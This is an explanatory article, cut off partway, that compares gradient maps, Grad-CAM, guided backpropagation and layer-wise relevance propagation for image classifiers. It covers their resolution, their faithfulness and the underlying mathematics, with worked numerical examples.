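# Layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation compared with Grad-CAM: resolution and faithfulness of image heatmaps

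## What a heatmap explanation is, and how Grad-CAM makes one

An image classifier takes a photograph and produces a number, the class score, for each category on a fixed list, with categories such as "tiger cat" or "school bus". A heatmap explanation, or attribution map, is an image-shaped array of numbers that represents how much each location in the photograph mattered to one of those scores. Software usually colours the array from blue to red and overlays it on the photograph.

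People use heatmaps to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) recounts a well-known failure from earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. A heatmap that highlights the snow strongly suggests this problem, which is hard to spot from a list of right and wrong answers.

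Heatmap methods differ in how finely they divide the photograph. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) score every pixel. Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, scores a few dozen or a few hundred large squares and then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the photograph. The pixel-level maps look much more informative, but researchers disagree about whether the extra detail reflects what the network computed. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what happens inside the network.

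### From pixels to class scores

Most of these methods began with convolutional neural networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a typical early one. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of learned weights that covers 7 × 7 pixels. The network slides each filter across the photograph two pixels at a time (a "stride" of two). At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter therefore produces one grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern matches the filter.

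ReLU then sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, again in steps of two, which shrinks the grid. After the first layer, the network has 96 feature maps of 55 × 55. Later layers apply new filters to the feature maps instead of the pixels, and after the fifth layer 256 feature maps of 6 × 6 remain. This is the last spatial layer, meaning the last whose activations form a grid over the image. The next layers take its 9,216 numbers as a single list and turn them into class scores. A final function, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities.

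Shrinking the grid lets units in higher layers cover larger parts of the photograph, which is one reason Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) give for doing it in *Striving for Simplicity*. The region of pixels that can affect an activation is its receptive field. In the network above, a first-layer activation has a receptive field of 7 × 7 pixels. Pooling combines three neighbouring positions in each direction, two pixels apart, so the receptive field grows to 11 × 11 and neighbouring cells now lie four pixels apart. With every further layer, the cells cover more pixels and lie further apart.

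Feature maps in deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. So the layers whose activations correspond most closely to "dog" also have the coarsest grids, which is why Grad-CAM's heatmaps have low resolution.

### The gradient of a class score

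The most basic of the heatmaps in this dispute is the plain gradient map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a classifier so simple that it needs no explaining: multiply each pixel value by a fixed weight, add everything up, and add a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given photograph $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

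$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $w$ is its gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when each pixel value alone changes a little. If the gradient for a pixel value is 0.3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.003. A single backward pass through the network, the procedure also used to adjust weights during training, computes all 150,528 rates (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). Simonyan and colleagues then keep the largest absolute gradient across the three colours at each pixel, which leaves one number per pixel.

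The backward pass treats each kind of layer differently. A convolution spreads the gradient back over its inputs with the same weights it used in the forward pass. Max pooling sends the gradient only to the position that held the maximum. ReLU lets the gradient through where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a ReLU layer with inputs of 1, 0, −1 and −10 receives gradients of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 from above and passes down 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. Guided backpropagation changes only this ReLU step.

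A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which is not quite the same as importance. Suppose a score equals the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, a small change to either doesn't change the score, so both gradients are zero. Yet setting both inputs to zero would reduce the score to zero. This is usually called saturation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it among the formal defects of gradient maps because a feature can change the prediction a great deal and still have a gradient near zero.

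### Why plain gradient maps look noisy

A plain gradient map usually shows scattered bright specks that are only roughly denser over the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give several possible reasons besides saturation. The specks may be accurate because the network depends on scattered pixels, or the gradient may change so sharply with small changes to the image that its value for any one photograph means little.

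Smilkov and colleagues tested the second idea by gradually adding random noise to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, and recording the gradient at a single pixel at each step. It changed substantially, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient, although the network classified every image correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of about 50 noisy copies of the photograph. The result looks cleaner, but they judged it by eye because there was no known right answer to compare it with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also points out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, so the cleaner map describes a slightly different function from the one that classified the photograph.

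In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues attribute the checkerboard pattern in gradients to the network's architecture, because max pooling sends the gradient to one position in each neighbourhood and none to the others. Strides have a similar effect. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time across a uniform 16 × 16 image. The gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every block of four and 1 at the rest, so it forms a regular pattern even though the image has none.

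Muzellec and colleagues found that fine-grained variation in the gradient increased sharply at each max-pooling step in ResNet50, a common 50-layer network. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, and replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the effect. Filtering out this variation barely worsened the gradient's predictions of how the score responds to small changes in the image, and it improved the heatmaps' results on tests that remove or restore pixels.

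Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained networks that were identical except for the activation function, which ranged from a heavily smoothed ReLU to something close to the ordinary one. Across several image datasets, sharper activation functions produced grainier gradient maps. They consider the grain a real property of ReLU networks, whose predictions sometimes depend on individual pixels. In their view, methods that smooth it away, including Grad-CAM, lose faithfulness because they explain a stand-in for the network.

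Both accounts can accept that the grain is a real property of the function, because the gradient is an exact derivative. They disagree about whether the grain has anything to do with why the network chose the class. The grain also appears in an untrained network, where it cannot encode anything the network learned about gazelles. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that sharp functions have grainy gradients, but this does not establish whether a given speck marks a pixel that mattered to the network's choice.

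*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether the noise in plain gradient maps encodes real features or results from the limits of the method. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) points to growing evidence that the way a network is trained also affects how clean its maps are. For now, a bright speck in a plain gradient map is weak evidence of that pixel's importance.

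### Grad-CAM step by step

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) stop the backward pass at the last spatial layer to avoid the noise from propagating further back. They expect this layer to offer the best compromise between meaning and location, because its activations already correspond to object parts and still have positions.

1. Run the photograph through the network. Keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last spatial layer and the score $y^c$ of the class in question, taken before softmax.
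2. Run the gradient of $y^c$ back as far as those feature maps. This gives one number for each cell $(i, j)$ of each feature map $k$.
3. Average these numbers over the $Z$ cells of each feature map. The average is the weight of that feature map for class $c$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply every feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and set negative sums to zero:

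$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with blends of the nearest values.

Suppose we use Grad-CAM to explain a "cat" score from two feature maps of four cells each. The first map responds to pointed ears. Its activations are 4, 0, 2 and 1, and the gradients of the score at those cells are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The average gradient, 0.5, is the map's weight. The second map responds to a dog's muzzle. Its activations are 0, 5, 0 and 5, and its gradients are −0.1, −0.3, −0.4 and 0, so its weight is −0.2. The weighted sum of the two maps is 2, −1, 1 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative values, which are at the cells with the muzzle, to zero, so the heatmap for "cat" is 2, 0, 1 and 0.

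The ReLU in step 4 sets negative cells to zero because Selvaraju and colleagues want only the evidence for the class. They reason that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the photograph. They report that without this step, the maps sometimes highlight more than the desired class and do worse at locating objects.

The averaging in step 3 comes from an older method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which works only for networks of a particular shape. Those networks average each feature map down to one number and compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

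$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

so the class score is literally a total over cells, and the heatmap is the list of what each cell put in. In such a network the gradient is the same at every cell of a feature map, and averaging it loses nothing. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, up to scale and the final ReLU. In other networks, such as the widely used VGG16 with its fully connected layers at the end, the gradient varies from cell to cell and the average discards the variation. This was the price of a method that works on almost any convolutional network without retraining.

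### The arithmetic of the grid

The resolution of a heatmap is the number of separate locations it can score before it is enlarged. In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues give the grid sizes for two standard networks as 14 × 14 for VGG16 and 7 × 7 for ResNet50. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each grid cell therefore corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels in VGG16 and 32 × 32 pixels in ResNet50.

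| Heatmap | Grid | Separate values | Pixels per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM on VGG16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 16 × 16 = 256 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet50 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 |

Interpolation turns the 49 values into a smooth map but adds no information. If a bird's eye and the twig behind it both lie within one 32 × 32 square, the enlarged map can't separate them. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their map for "tiger cat" clearly shows where the cat is, but it is too coarse to show why the network predicted that particular kind of cat, such as whether it relied on the stripes.

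Each cell can also be affected by a larger area of the image than the table suggests. In VGG16, a cell in the last spatial layer has a receptive field of 196 × 196 pixels after thirteen 3 × 3 convolutions and the four pooling steps among them, so most of the photograph can affect it. Neighbouring cells are only 16 pixels apart. Drawing a cell's value on one 16 × 16 square is a reasonable convention because the grid keeps the layout of the image, but the activation may depend a good deal on pixels outside that square.

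Hartley and colleagues argue that single pixels are too low-level to explain a decision in a way a person can follow, while Grad-CAM's large squares risk being inaccurate or even misleading. Their method scores irregular patches of intermediate size.

### Sharp and wrong, or right and off the object

Resolution does not measure whether a heatmap is correct, and "correct" can mean two things. Localization is how much of the heatmap falls on the object or region that an evaluator expects. Faithfulness is how well the heatmap reflects what the model used for its prediction, whether or not it looks sensible to a person.

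Suppose a classifier is trained on horse photographs that mostly carry a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner, and it comes to depend on the watermark. Its "horse" score collapses when the watermark is covered but barely moves when the horse is covered. One method produces a crisp heatmap of the mane, legs and tail at the photograph's full resolution. This heatmap would pass any localization test with a box around the horse, but it is wrong about what the classifier uses. Another method's heatmap has only 49 values and shows a single blurred patch in the lower left corner. It correctly locates what the classifier uses, though it misses the horse entirely.

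The blurred patch cannot separate the watermark from the grass behind it. The lettering is 12 pixels high and 60 pixels wide, so it fits into two or three squares of the 7 × 7 grid, along with some of the grass. High resolution is desirable because a pixel-level map would show whether the network relied on the lettering or the grass, provided the map was also faithful.

Researchers measure the two properties in different ways. For localization, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the part of each Grad-CAM map above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece and compared it with boxes drawn by people. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM did modestly better, with an error of 56.5% against 61.1% for boxes derived from the plain gradient. Both figures include the 30.4% of photographs that the network misclassified, since a wrong class counts as a miss. In the watermark case, finding the object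 more accurately would not make the heatmap more faithful.

The Grad-CAM paper tested faithfulness by comparing heatmaps with the network's behaviour under occlusion, which means covering one patch of the photograph at a time and recording how far the score drops. Over 2,510 photographs, Grad-CAM's ranking of locations correlated with the occlusion results at 0.254 and guided backpropagation's at 0.168, neither of which is high. Testing with patches might favour Grad-CAM because its map is also made of patches, but multiplying the two maps together, which gives a sharp picture, did slightly better than either at 0.261.

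The Grad-CAM paper's best practical example is a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses on 250 web images of each. Grad-CAM maps showed that faces and hairstyles drove its predictions. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Retraining with more female doctors and male nurses raised accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82% to 90%. No localization test would have caught the original network's shortcut, because a face lies inside any box drawn around a person. Grad-CAM's coarse grid was enough to reveal it because faces and hairstyles were large features in the images.

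Occlusion also shows that a network can detect something strongly without using it much for the class in question. In one photograph of a car, Zeiler and Fergus found that the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, yet the class probability depended most on the wheel. A faithful heatmap has to highlight the regions that the class probability depends on.

A method is class-discriminative if its map changes when a different class is chosen. For a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, Grad-CAM's "cat" map covers the cat and its "dog" map covers the dog, while Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two guided backpropagation maps were nearly identical. A map that stays the same for both classes can hardly explain why the network preferred one of them. But a class-discriminative map can still miss evidence the network used, such as the watermark.

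In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on methods of the Grad-CAM type, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) treat faithfulness and localization separately for these reasons, and they find that papers still measure them with differing protocols. It can be impossible to tell from a single photograph which of the two has failed. *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog beside a book, which VGG-16 labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient highlights the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. Either the Grad-CAM map is wrong or the network relies on the book to predict "greyhound".

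### What each method was for

Some of the later disagreement about these methods comes from judging them on tasks their inventors did not design them for. In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus presented deconvolution, which projects a single activation back to the pixels, to see what patterns activate a feature map and to design better networks. A month later Simonyan and colleagues offered the gradient map as a way to rank pixels by their influence on a class score and to find objects without training on hand-drawn boxes. Springenberg and colleagues devised guided backpropagation in 2014 because they had built a network without max pooling and needed a variant of deconvolution to visualize its features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to split the classifier's output into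 contributions from single pixels, so that an expert could verify a decision. Grad-CAM followed in 2016, with formal publication in 2017, and Selvaraju and colleagues meant it to locate the evidence for one chosen class and to help people judge how far to trust a network. People only later began to read the output of deconvolution and guided backpropagation as the reason for a classification.

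## How guided backpropagation makes sharp heatmaps

Guided backpropagation runs the same backward pass to the pixels as the plain gradient, changing only the step at each ReLU. This change turns the plain gradient's scattered specks into a heatmap that resembles a pencil drawing of the object.

### Three rules for the same ReLU

During the backward pass, each ReLU receives a number from the layer above, which we can call the signal. In the plain gradient, the signal is the rate at which the class score changes with that ReLU's output. Let $R$ be the signal and $y$ the input that the ReLU had in the forward pass. Each method passes down a value $T$:

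$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,R \qquad T_{\text{deconvolution}} = \mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient method passes the signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU was active, deconvolution only if the signal is positive, and guided backpropagation only if both are true.

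| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To examine one activation with deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus set all the others in its layer to zero and worked back down to the pixels. At each layer they undid the pooling, applied a ReLU and then ran the layer's filters in reverse. Undoing max pooling requires "switches", which record the position of the maximum in each window.

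Springenberg and colleagues had no switches because their network had no max pooling. Deconvolution still produced recognizable patterns for the first three layers, but no sharp structure for higher ones. They reasoned that a unit in a high layer responds to many variants of a pattern, so no single picture represents it, and the reconstruction needs information from a particular photograph. They got that information from the record of which ReLUs were active. They also blocked negative signals, because these come through neurons that lower the activation they wanted to visualize.

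*Striving for Simplicity* compared guided backpropagation with deconvolution by replacing the strides in a trained network with 2 × 2 max pooling, which provided the switches that deconvolution uses. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while deconvolution failed without them. Because this pooling was added artificially, the paper also tried a network trained with max pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. The paper judged the pictures by eye and did not test whether they explain a classification.

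Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, defend using guided backpropagation maps as explanations. A pixel can support a class by activating a feature that counts for it or by suppressing a feature that counts against it. They consider the second kind of evidence less useful to show, because any photograph lacks far more features than it contains. They trained a network to detect photo orientation and computed guided maps for its predictions. In a correctly classified indoor photograph, the map outlined a light fixture. In an upside-down photograph classified as upright, it outlined a wine glass, and they suggest that the network mistook the glass for a light fixture. They call such readings necessarily speculative. Covering the glass and checking whether the prediction changed would be a more direct test.

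### What the missing negative signals cost

A network with two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, is enough to show what guided backpropagation leaves out:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 3 \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 3x_2) = 1 \qquad S = h_1 - h_2 = 2$$

Both hidden neurons are active. The signal at $h_1$ is 1 and the signal at $h_2$ is −1, so the gradient is

$$1\cdot(2, -1) + (-1)\cdot(-1, 3) = (3, -4).$$

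Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal at $h_2$ and returns $(2, -1)$. The $-1$ for $x_2$ remains because the method removes negative signals only at ReLUs, and there is no ReLU between $x_2$ and the negative weight that links it to $h_1$.

If $x_2$ rises from 1 to 1.1, $h_1$ falls to 2.9, $h_2$ rises to 1.3 and the score falls from 2 to 1.6. The gradient predicts this drop of 0.4 exactly, whereas the guided value would predict a drop of 0.1. The guided map also wrongly ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, since the score is more sensitive to $x_2$.

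The vector $(2, -1)$ is the exact gradient of $h_1$ alone. Guided backpropagation has in effect deleted $h_2$ from the network, and with it any information about how strongly $h_2$ counts against the class. Suppose the same two neurons feed four classes:

| Class score | Value | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| $h_1 - h_2$ | 2 | (3, −4) | (2, −1) |
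| $h_1 - 5h_2$ | −2 | (7, −16) | (2, −1) |
| $h_2 - h_1$ | −2 | (−3, 4) | (−1, 3) |

The guided map is identical for three classes with quite different scores. It changes for the fourth, so the choice of class can affect the map, but only through the positive signals.

An input can even affect the score and never show up. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

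$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

With $x_1 = 3$, the score falls from 2 to 1 to 0 as $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1 to 2. But guided backpropagation and deconvolution assign $x_2$ a value of zero for every input, because the signal that arrives at $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is never positive.

This violates a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(a). If an input and a baseline (a neutral reference such as a black image) differ in a single feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero value. The plain gradient also fails this requirement, but only where saturation makes the function flat. In the network above, the gradient correctly gives −1 for $x_2$ at the point (3, 1), while guided backpropagation gives zero even though the score falls steadily as $x_2$ increases.

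Deleting the ReLU around $x_2$ would not change the network's output for inputs that are zero or positive, but guided backpropagation would then return −1 for $x_2$ at the same point. The map therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes.

A pixel in a real network feeds many filters, so a permanent zero is unlikely, but the omission still matters. For example, a classifier could lower its "horse" score when it detects stripes, and a slatted fence in front of a horse could trigger the stripe detector. Removing the fence would then raise the score, but the guided "horse" map leaves out this effect because guided backpropagation discards the negative signal at the stripe detector.

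Grad-CAM also discards negative values, but only once, after summing all the feature maps at each cell. In the earlier "cat" example, that sum included the evidence from the dog-muzzle feature map. Guided backpropagation discards such evidence at every ReLU during the backward pass.

### Why the map resembles the photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), traced the sharpness of guided backpropagation heatmaps to two things the backward pass keeps from the forward pass: the ReLU mask (which ReLUs were active) and the pooling switches. Both are specific to the photograph, and in the early layers they are laid out on a fine grid.

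In tests of eight combinations of backward rules, object edges appeared only when the backward pass blocked negative signals. Using the pooling switches, instead of sending each value to the centre of its window, made a slight difference. The variant that also applied the ReLU mask, which is close to guided backpropagation, gave the sharpest images.

In another experiment with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the masks and switches from one photograph and changed the neuron at which the backward pass started. They tried the most active neuron, a randomly chosen neuron, and a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The pictures barely differed, particularly when the starting layer was deep. They concluded that the pictures depend mainly on the masks and switches and only slightly on the chosen neuron.

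Combined with GrabCut, a standard program for cutting objects out of photographs, the maps came close to the best published results for outlining foreground objects. So the maps contained information about where an object was, even though changing the class neuron could not make them highlight a particular object.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain mathematically why such a map can look like the photograph. They begin with a small network that has one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that outputs class scores. They assume that $N$ is large and draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero, so the network is untrained.

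At each patch of the image, the backward pass adds up the filters, multiplying each by the signal it receives. Consider patches of just two pixels and four filters: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The patch (1, 1) activates the first two filters, whose sum is (1, 1). The patch (1, −1) activates (1, 0) and (0, −1), whose sum is (1, −1). In both cases, adding up the active filters reproduces the patch. They are active precisely because they point roughly towards it, and their sideways parts cancel. For random Gaussian filters $w$ with standard deviation $c$ and a patch $y$, the average is

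$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbb{1}[w^{T}y > 0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

In this network, guided backpropagation multiplies the active filters by signals that are positive or zero and average $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Each patch therefore contributes a scaled copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to the image. The result does not depend on the class.

Both sign checks are necessary in this network. The plain gradient uses only active filters, but their signals are negative as often as positive, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. Deconvolution uses only positive signals but also includes the inactive filters, which point away from the patch. The four filters in the example add up to (0, 0), so deconvolution also gives noise.

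Deconvolution doesn't check whether a filter responded to the patch, but max pooling largely makes up for this. The largest value in a pooling window is usually positive, so the switches mostly select filters that responded, and deconvolution then behaves much like guided backpropagation. The selection is imperfect because a window may contain no positive value, and because pooling discards a positive value when the window contains a larger one. Nie and colleagues suggest that this imperfect selection is why deconvolution pictures have odd textures.

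Small filters also help, because the number of filters needed for a good copy grows with the number of values in a patch. For a 3 × 3 colour patch, which has 27 values, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters would keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected neuron takes in all 150,528 values of the photograph, so a fully connected layer would need far more neurons.

In the proof, each copy is divided by the patch's length $\lVert y \rVert$, so the sum equals the original image only if all patches have about the same length. For deeper random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signals reaching the first layer are still approximately independent and Gaussian, so the result should carry over.

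Their experiments with random weights match these predictions well:

- In a small convolutional network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation gave a recognizable picture of a tabby cat. Adding max pooling made deconvolution's picture recognizable too.
- In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons, all three methods gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller image, guided backpropagation's picture was worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.
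- In a random copy of VGG-16, guided backpropagation and deconvolution both reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

A detailed, recognizable map is therefore no evidence by itself that a network has learned anything about the object.

### From random weights to trained ones

The theorem does not apply to trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent random draws. Nie and colleagues offer a looser argument for these networks. Trained filters respond to some kinds of patch but not to others. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, so patches without edges are filtered out. Filters in higher layers remove more patches, and guided backpropagation redraws what remains, which Nie and colleagues call partial image recovery.

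To explain why the result hardly depends on the class, they compared the weights of two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found nearly identical histograms. They infer that the backward pass from any neuron in the layer gives nearly the same picture, in which case it makes little difference how a class weights the neurons.

This inference is weak. A histogram shows how many weights are large or small, but not which feature maps and positions they belong to. Two neurons could have identical histograms even if one responds to ears and the other to wheels. The claim about trained networks therefore rests on the experiments.

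Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up, leaving the later layers random. As they loaded more layers, the guided map lost more of the background, up to the last block of convolutional layers. The map stayed almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Those layers combine features into class scores, so the guided map seems to depend very little on how the network tells one class from another.

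But the map did depend on the learned convolutional filters. Nie and colleagues also compared guided backpropagation with a simple edge detector, which marked edges everywhere, while guided backpropagation left out some of the background. Every class score depends on which patches pass through the filters, and the map carries information about that. Their conclusion that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions is therefore too strong for trained networks.

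They also measured how much the maps change with the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked two classes at random and computed the distance between the maps for those classes. Guided maps changed far less than plain gradient maps, which supports the claim that guided maps are nearly constant across classes. The small differences may still contain class information, and later researchers tested for this.

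The same measurement is poor evidence that the plain gradient is any better. The gradient's maps also differed greatly between classes in a copy of VGG-16 with random weights, and two patterns of noise can differ greatly without either being informative. Mahendran and Vedaldi also saw little change in the gradient picture when they switched neurons in AlexNet. They compared the pictures by eye, though, and the cloud of specks may have stayed in the same place while the individual specks changed.

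A similar problem affects the test with an adversarial image, a photograph altered almost invisibly to mislead the network. Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot and the guided map barely changed. They take this as confirmation that only the gradient is sensitive to the class. But Smilkov and colleagues had shown that faint noise can change the gradient considerably even when the network's answer stays the same. The change in the gradient map is therefore weaker evidence about class sensitivity than the guided map's result, which stayed nearly the same even though the network's answer changed.

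The sharpness also varies with the architecture. Nie and colleagues found grid-like textures in the maps for ResNet50, which has connections that skip layers, and suspected that these connections caused them. In an example from ResNet34, Ayyar and colleagues describe the guided map as only slightly sharper than the plain gradient.

### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues tried to get both fine detail and class discrimination by multiplying two maps. They multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map $L^c$, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map $g^c$:

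$$G^c(p) = L^c_{\text{enlarged}}(p)\; g^c(p)$$

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation heatmap by the Grad-CAM heatmap. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the Grad-CAM heatmap for "cat" is close to zero over the dog, so the multiplication removes the dog and leaves a detailed heatmap of the cat.

Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the class discrimination to Grad-CAM and the high resolution to guided backpropagation. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value in the enlarged Grad-CAM map, so almost all the contrast between them in the multiplied map comes from guided backpropagation. Multiplying the maps therefore does not make the fine detail more class-discriminative.

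Suppose the guided map has a value of 0.9 at the edge of a stripe on the cat and 0.1 on the plain fur next to it. If Grad-CAM gives both points a value of 2 for "tiger cat", multiplying the maps gives 1.8 and 0.2. If it gives them 0.5 for "lynx", the results are 0.45 and 0.05. The stripe's edge scores nine times as much as the fur for both classes. As long as the guided map is nearly the same for every class, switching classes changes the brightness of this part of the combined map but not its pattern. Visible stripes in the "tiger cat" map are therefore weak evidence that the network used stripes to score "tiger cat" above "lynx".

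Multiplying the two maps also preserves the omissions of both. A pixel that guided backpropagation sets to zero stays zero in the product, however much that pixel affects the score. And if Grad-CAM highlights the wrong region, the product shows sharp detail in the wrong region.

In the Grad-CAM paper's occlusion test, Guided Grad-CAM did only slightly better than Grad-CAM alone. A single patch could hide both the stripe and the fur, so the test could support the choice of region but not show whether the detail within it was right.

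## How layer-wise relevance propagation divides a class score among pixels

LRP sends the class score itself back through the network, whereas the plain gradient and guided backpropagation send back rates of change. It divides the score among the neurons of the top layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, and continues until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. A pixel with a relevance of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 of the score, and a pixel with −0.3 counts against the class by the same amount.

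### Conservation and the simplest rule

A linear model's score is easy to divide among its inputs because each input contributes its value times its weight. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to measurements of how people walk, starts from this case. LRP tries to find each input's contribution in a network with many layers.

Bach and colleagues require conservation, which means that the relevances in every layer add up to the class score:

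$$S = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

Here $j$ indexes the neurons of one layer, $i$ those of the layer below, and $p$ the pixels. Bach and colleagues define LRP by such constraints, so the name covers any propagation rule that satisfies them.

A map can satisfy conservation and still be very poor. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples, one that spreads the score evenly over the whole photograph and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues give a subtler example, which divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Every input then gets the same sign as the score, so an input that counted against the class appears to support it.

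They prefer a rule that keeps the signs. Later authors call it LRP-0:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Lower neuron $i$ contributes $a_i w_{ij}$ to the input of upper neuron $j$, where $a_i$ is the activation of $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from $i$ to $j$. Neuron $i$ receives a fraction of $j$'s relevance equal to the fraction of $j$'s input it contributed.

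The two-input network from the previous section had $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 3$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 3x_2) = 1$ and a score of $h_1 - h_2 = 2$. LRP-0 gives $h_1$ a relevance of 3 and $h_2$ a relevance of −1. The inputs contributed 4 and −1 to $h_1$, so they receive 4 and −1 from it. They contributed −2 and 3 to $h_2$, whose relevance is negative, so they receive 2 and −3. The totals are 6 for $x_1$ and −4 for $x_2$, which add up to the score of 2.

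### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

The gradient of this score was (3, −4). Multiplying it by the inputs, 2 and 1, also gives (6, −4). The same thing happens in every ReLU network without biases (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums).

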